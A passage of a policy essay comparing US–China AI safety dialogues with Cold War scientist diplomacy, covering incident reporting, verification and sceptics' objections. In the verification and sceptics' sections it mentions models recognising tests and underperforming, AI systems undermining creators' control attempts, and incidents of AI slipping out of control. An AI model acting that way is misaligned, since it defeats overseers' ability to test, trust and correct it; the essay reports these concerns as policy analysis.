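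Huxiu's commentator suspects that this near miss led to the incident channel, although neither government has connected the two. If so, it made leaders want something that experts had already been discussing, roughly as the Cuban missile crisis did in the test-ban talks. The experts' contribution would be hard to isolate. The Tsinghua scenario came from talks with Europeans, and an American official who had read about the ship could have thought of a hotline without expert talks, since Washington and Moscow had set one up in 1963.

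Neither IDAIS nor CISS names a decision that any government took because of its meetings. CISS recommends inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers to increase the talks' effect on policy, so its organisers evidently thought the talks could influence policy more. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed a core participant in the US–China Track II talks for its article on the November agenda, but this shows only that a journalist thought the person worth consulting. Contact with Chinese officials is therefore the best-documented step from the talks to government policy. Any evidence of later steps is probably in government files and the memories of people still in office.

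### How AI compares with the Cold War cases

In the Cold War cases, governments agreed to treaties when leaders on both sides wanted them. Trump and Xi seem to want a way to warn each other about accidents, but there is little sign that either wants to limit what his country's companies develop. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

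The race is also close. Huxiu cites a Stanford University index from earlier in 2026 in which people comparing answers preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one only about 55 per cent of the time. Matthew Evangelista thought that rough equality between the superpowers' nuclear forces helped them cooperate in the 1970s. But each superpower could then destroy the other many times over, so it lost little by stopping, while an AI company a few months ahead of its rival has more to lose.

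**Access to leaders.** The scientists' access looks lopsided, much as it did in the 1960s. IDAIS's participants met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai, and CISS does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance. IDAIS reports no comparable meeting with American officials, and none of its four meetings took place in the United States. If Evangelista's theory of centralised states applies to China, an idea accepted by the leaders in Beijing will also meet less obstruction than one accepted by the White House. A dialogue that reaches only Beijing may therefore do little to change American policy.

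Private companies build the most capable AI systems, whereas governments built the nuclear weapons that Pugwash discussed and employed the people who understood them. Officials cannot use the new channel to report an incident that a company has not told them about, and CISS notes that corporate leadership of the technology may weaken a state's control over it.

The workshops on chemical weapons are a better precedent for AI safety dialogues than the talks on missile defence, because they relied on companies' cooperation. The Singapore meetings also include company employees. However, chemical firms had less at stake. They could accept inspections because weapons were a misuse of their products, whereas inspectors may object to the product an AI company most wants to sell.

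Soviet and American physicists could seldom talk to each other in 1960. American and Chinese AI researchers can read each other's papers and download many of each other's models, so another meeting is less likely to give anyone a new idea. The dialogues also share participants. Seven of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement, so the number of dialogues overstates the number of independent groups that agree. This familiarity has some value, because people who have argued for three years can speak more frankly than strangers. But with official talks under way, governments have less need for scientists to carry messages. In 1967, Mai Van Bo wanted to deal with someone who could speak for Washington, and Chinese diplomats now have such a person in Bessent.

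Negotiators need proposals that somebody can check, and many of the scientists' requests are too broad for that. If the two governments promised to report within 24 hours any case in which an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation's computers, each would have some chance of catching the other in a failure to report, because the victim will sometimes notice the intrusion. A ban on systems that can deceive their creators, which the Beijing statement recommended, would be harder to check. An inspector would have to provoke the deception in a test, and Casper and Mindermann warn that a model may recognise the test and perform below its ability. Seismologists had a similar problem with explosions muffled in caverns, although a bomb did not behave differently when it was monitored.

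The reporting rule would need a threshold, and the choice matters as much as the number of inspections did in 1962. Huxiu cites a British research organisation's count of 306 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems slipped out of control. Reporting all of them would have meant about ten alerts a day, and officials would soon have stopped reading them carefully. With a very high threshold, the first alert might come after the damage. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagree about who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and Beijing does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. Scientists could help by working together to classify past incidents and find out where they disagree.

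They could also copy the 1988 joint measurement of nuclear explosions by having American and Chinese testers examine the same model with their own methods and compare results. If the model were open-weight, meaning that anybody can download its trained parameters, neither side would have to reveal a secret system. Bessent has spoken of exchanging testing methods, which is a smaller step, but a joint test would show whether the methods produce the same results.

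**Speed.** The ABM Treaty came eight years after the paper at Udaipur, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature 19 years after the first chemical workshop. AI changes much faster than that. The Singapore report says new models had abruptly raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. This was one of the developments since the first meeting in 2025 that led to a change in the report's priorities.

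Multiple warheads are the most worrying precedent, because negotiators had less than two years to stop them before deployment made a ban much harder to verify. Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Casper and Mindermann put these models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. Governments that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from the public might therefore have less than a year to act after it first appeared. Scientists' proposals can move that quickly, as the one for sealed seismic stations did in 1962, but the treaty that followed did not use them. An arrangement for reporting incidents or comparing tests is probably a more realistic aim than a list of banned abilities, since it would not become obsolete with each new model.

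### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can argue that Chinese participants are no freer than Soviet ones were. Gordon Barrett found that China used its Pugwash delegation to pursue state interests in the 1950s, and a centre that works for three ministries has good reason not to contradict them in front of foreigners. The usual reply, that state ties bring access, is partly right, but it does not help with secret projects. Most Soviet biologists did not know about their country's weapons programme. A professor at Tsinghua may know as little about a military AI laboratory, and a professor at Berkeley may not know what an American company is training. Dialogues are a poor way to find out what the other side is hiding, but they can still be useful for work that each side can repeat at home, such as testing a public model.

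A second objection is that the talks could give away useful knowledge. Methods that make an agent safe also tend to make it reliable, and the Singapore report says worries about agents' reliability and security are holding back their adoption. An American who explains how to fix these problems may be helping a Chinese competitor, and vice versa. Suspicion was already high before the September talks. Huxiu reports that American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", training a model on the answers of a rival's model.

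Casper and Mindermann reply that managing risks is often in everybody's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That exception is hard to apply because participants may not know what they are revealing. Thomas Cochran and Steve Fetter may have unknowingly revealed sensitive information through their readings of a Soviet warhead in 1989. AI researchers could do the same by sharing a detailed test for biological weapons skills, which might show a developer what to train for. They can lower the risk by keeping to public models and incident reports and by letting security specialists check the material first, though this would also make the meetings duller and slower.

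The statements may also have no effect. Sceptics can cite the scientists' own words to show that companies built much of what the scientists had asked them not to build. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit systems that can deceive their creators. In July 2025 the participants in Shanghai said that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. By July 2026 the Singapore report described such behaviour as a major challenge for safety testing, and said that leading developers increasingly used AI to oversee other AI.

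Defenders can answer that the Beijing statement was a first attempt and that later ones are more practical. The move from bans to testing and incident reporting brings the scientists closer to what the two governments are discussing. Leaders have also begun to endorse human control of AI in public, but they gave up almost nothing by doing so, and a government could repeat the phrase for years without changing any of its systems. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Only governments and companies can put those incentives in place, though scientists can describe them at a meeting.
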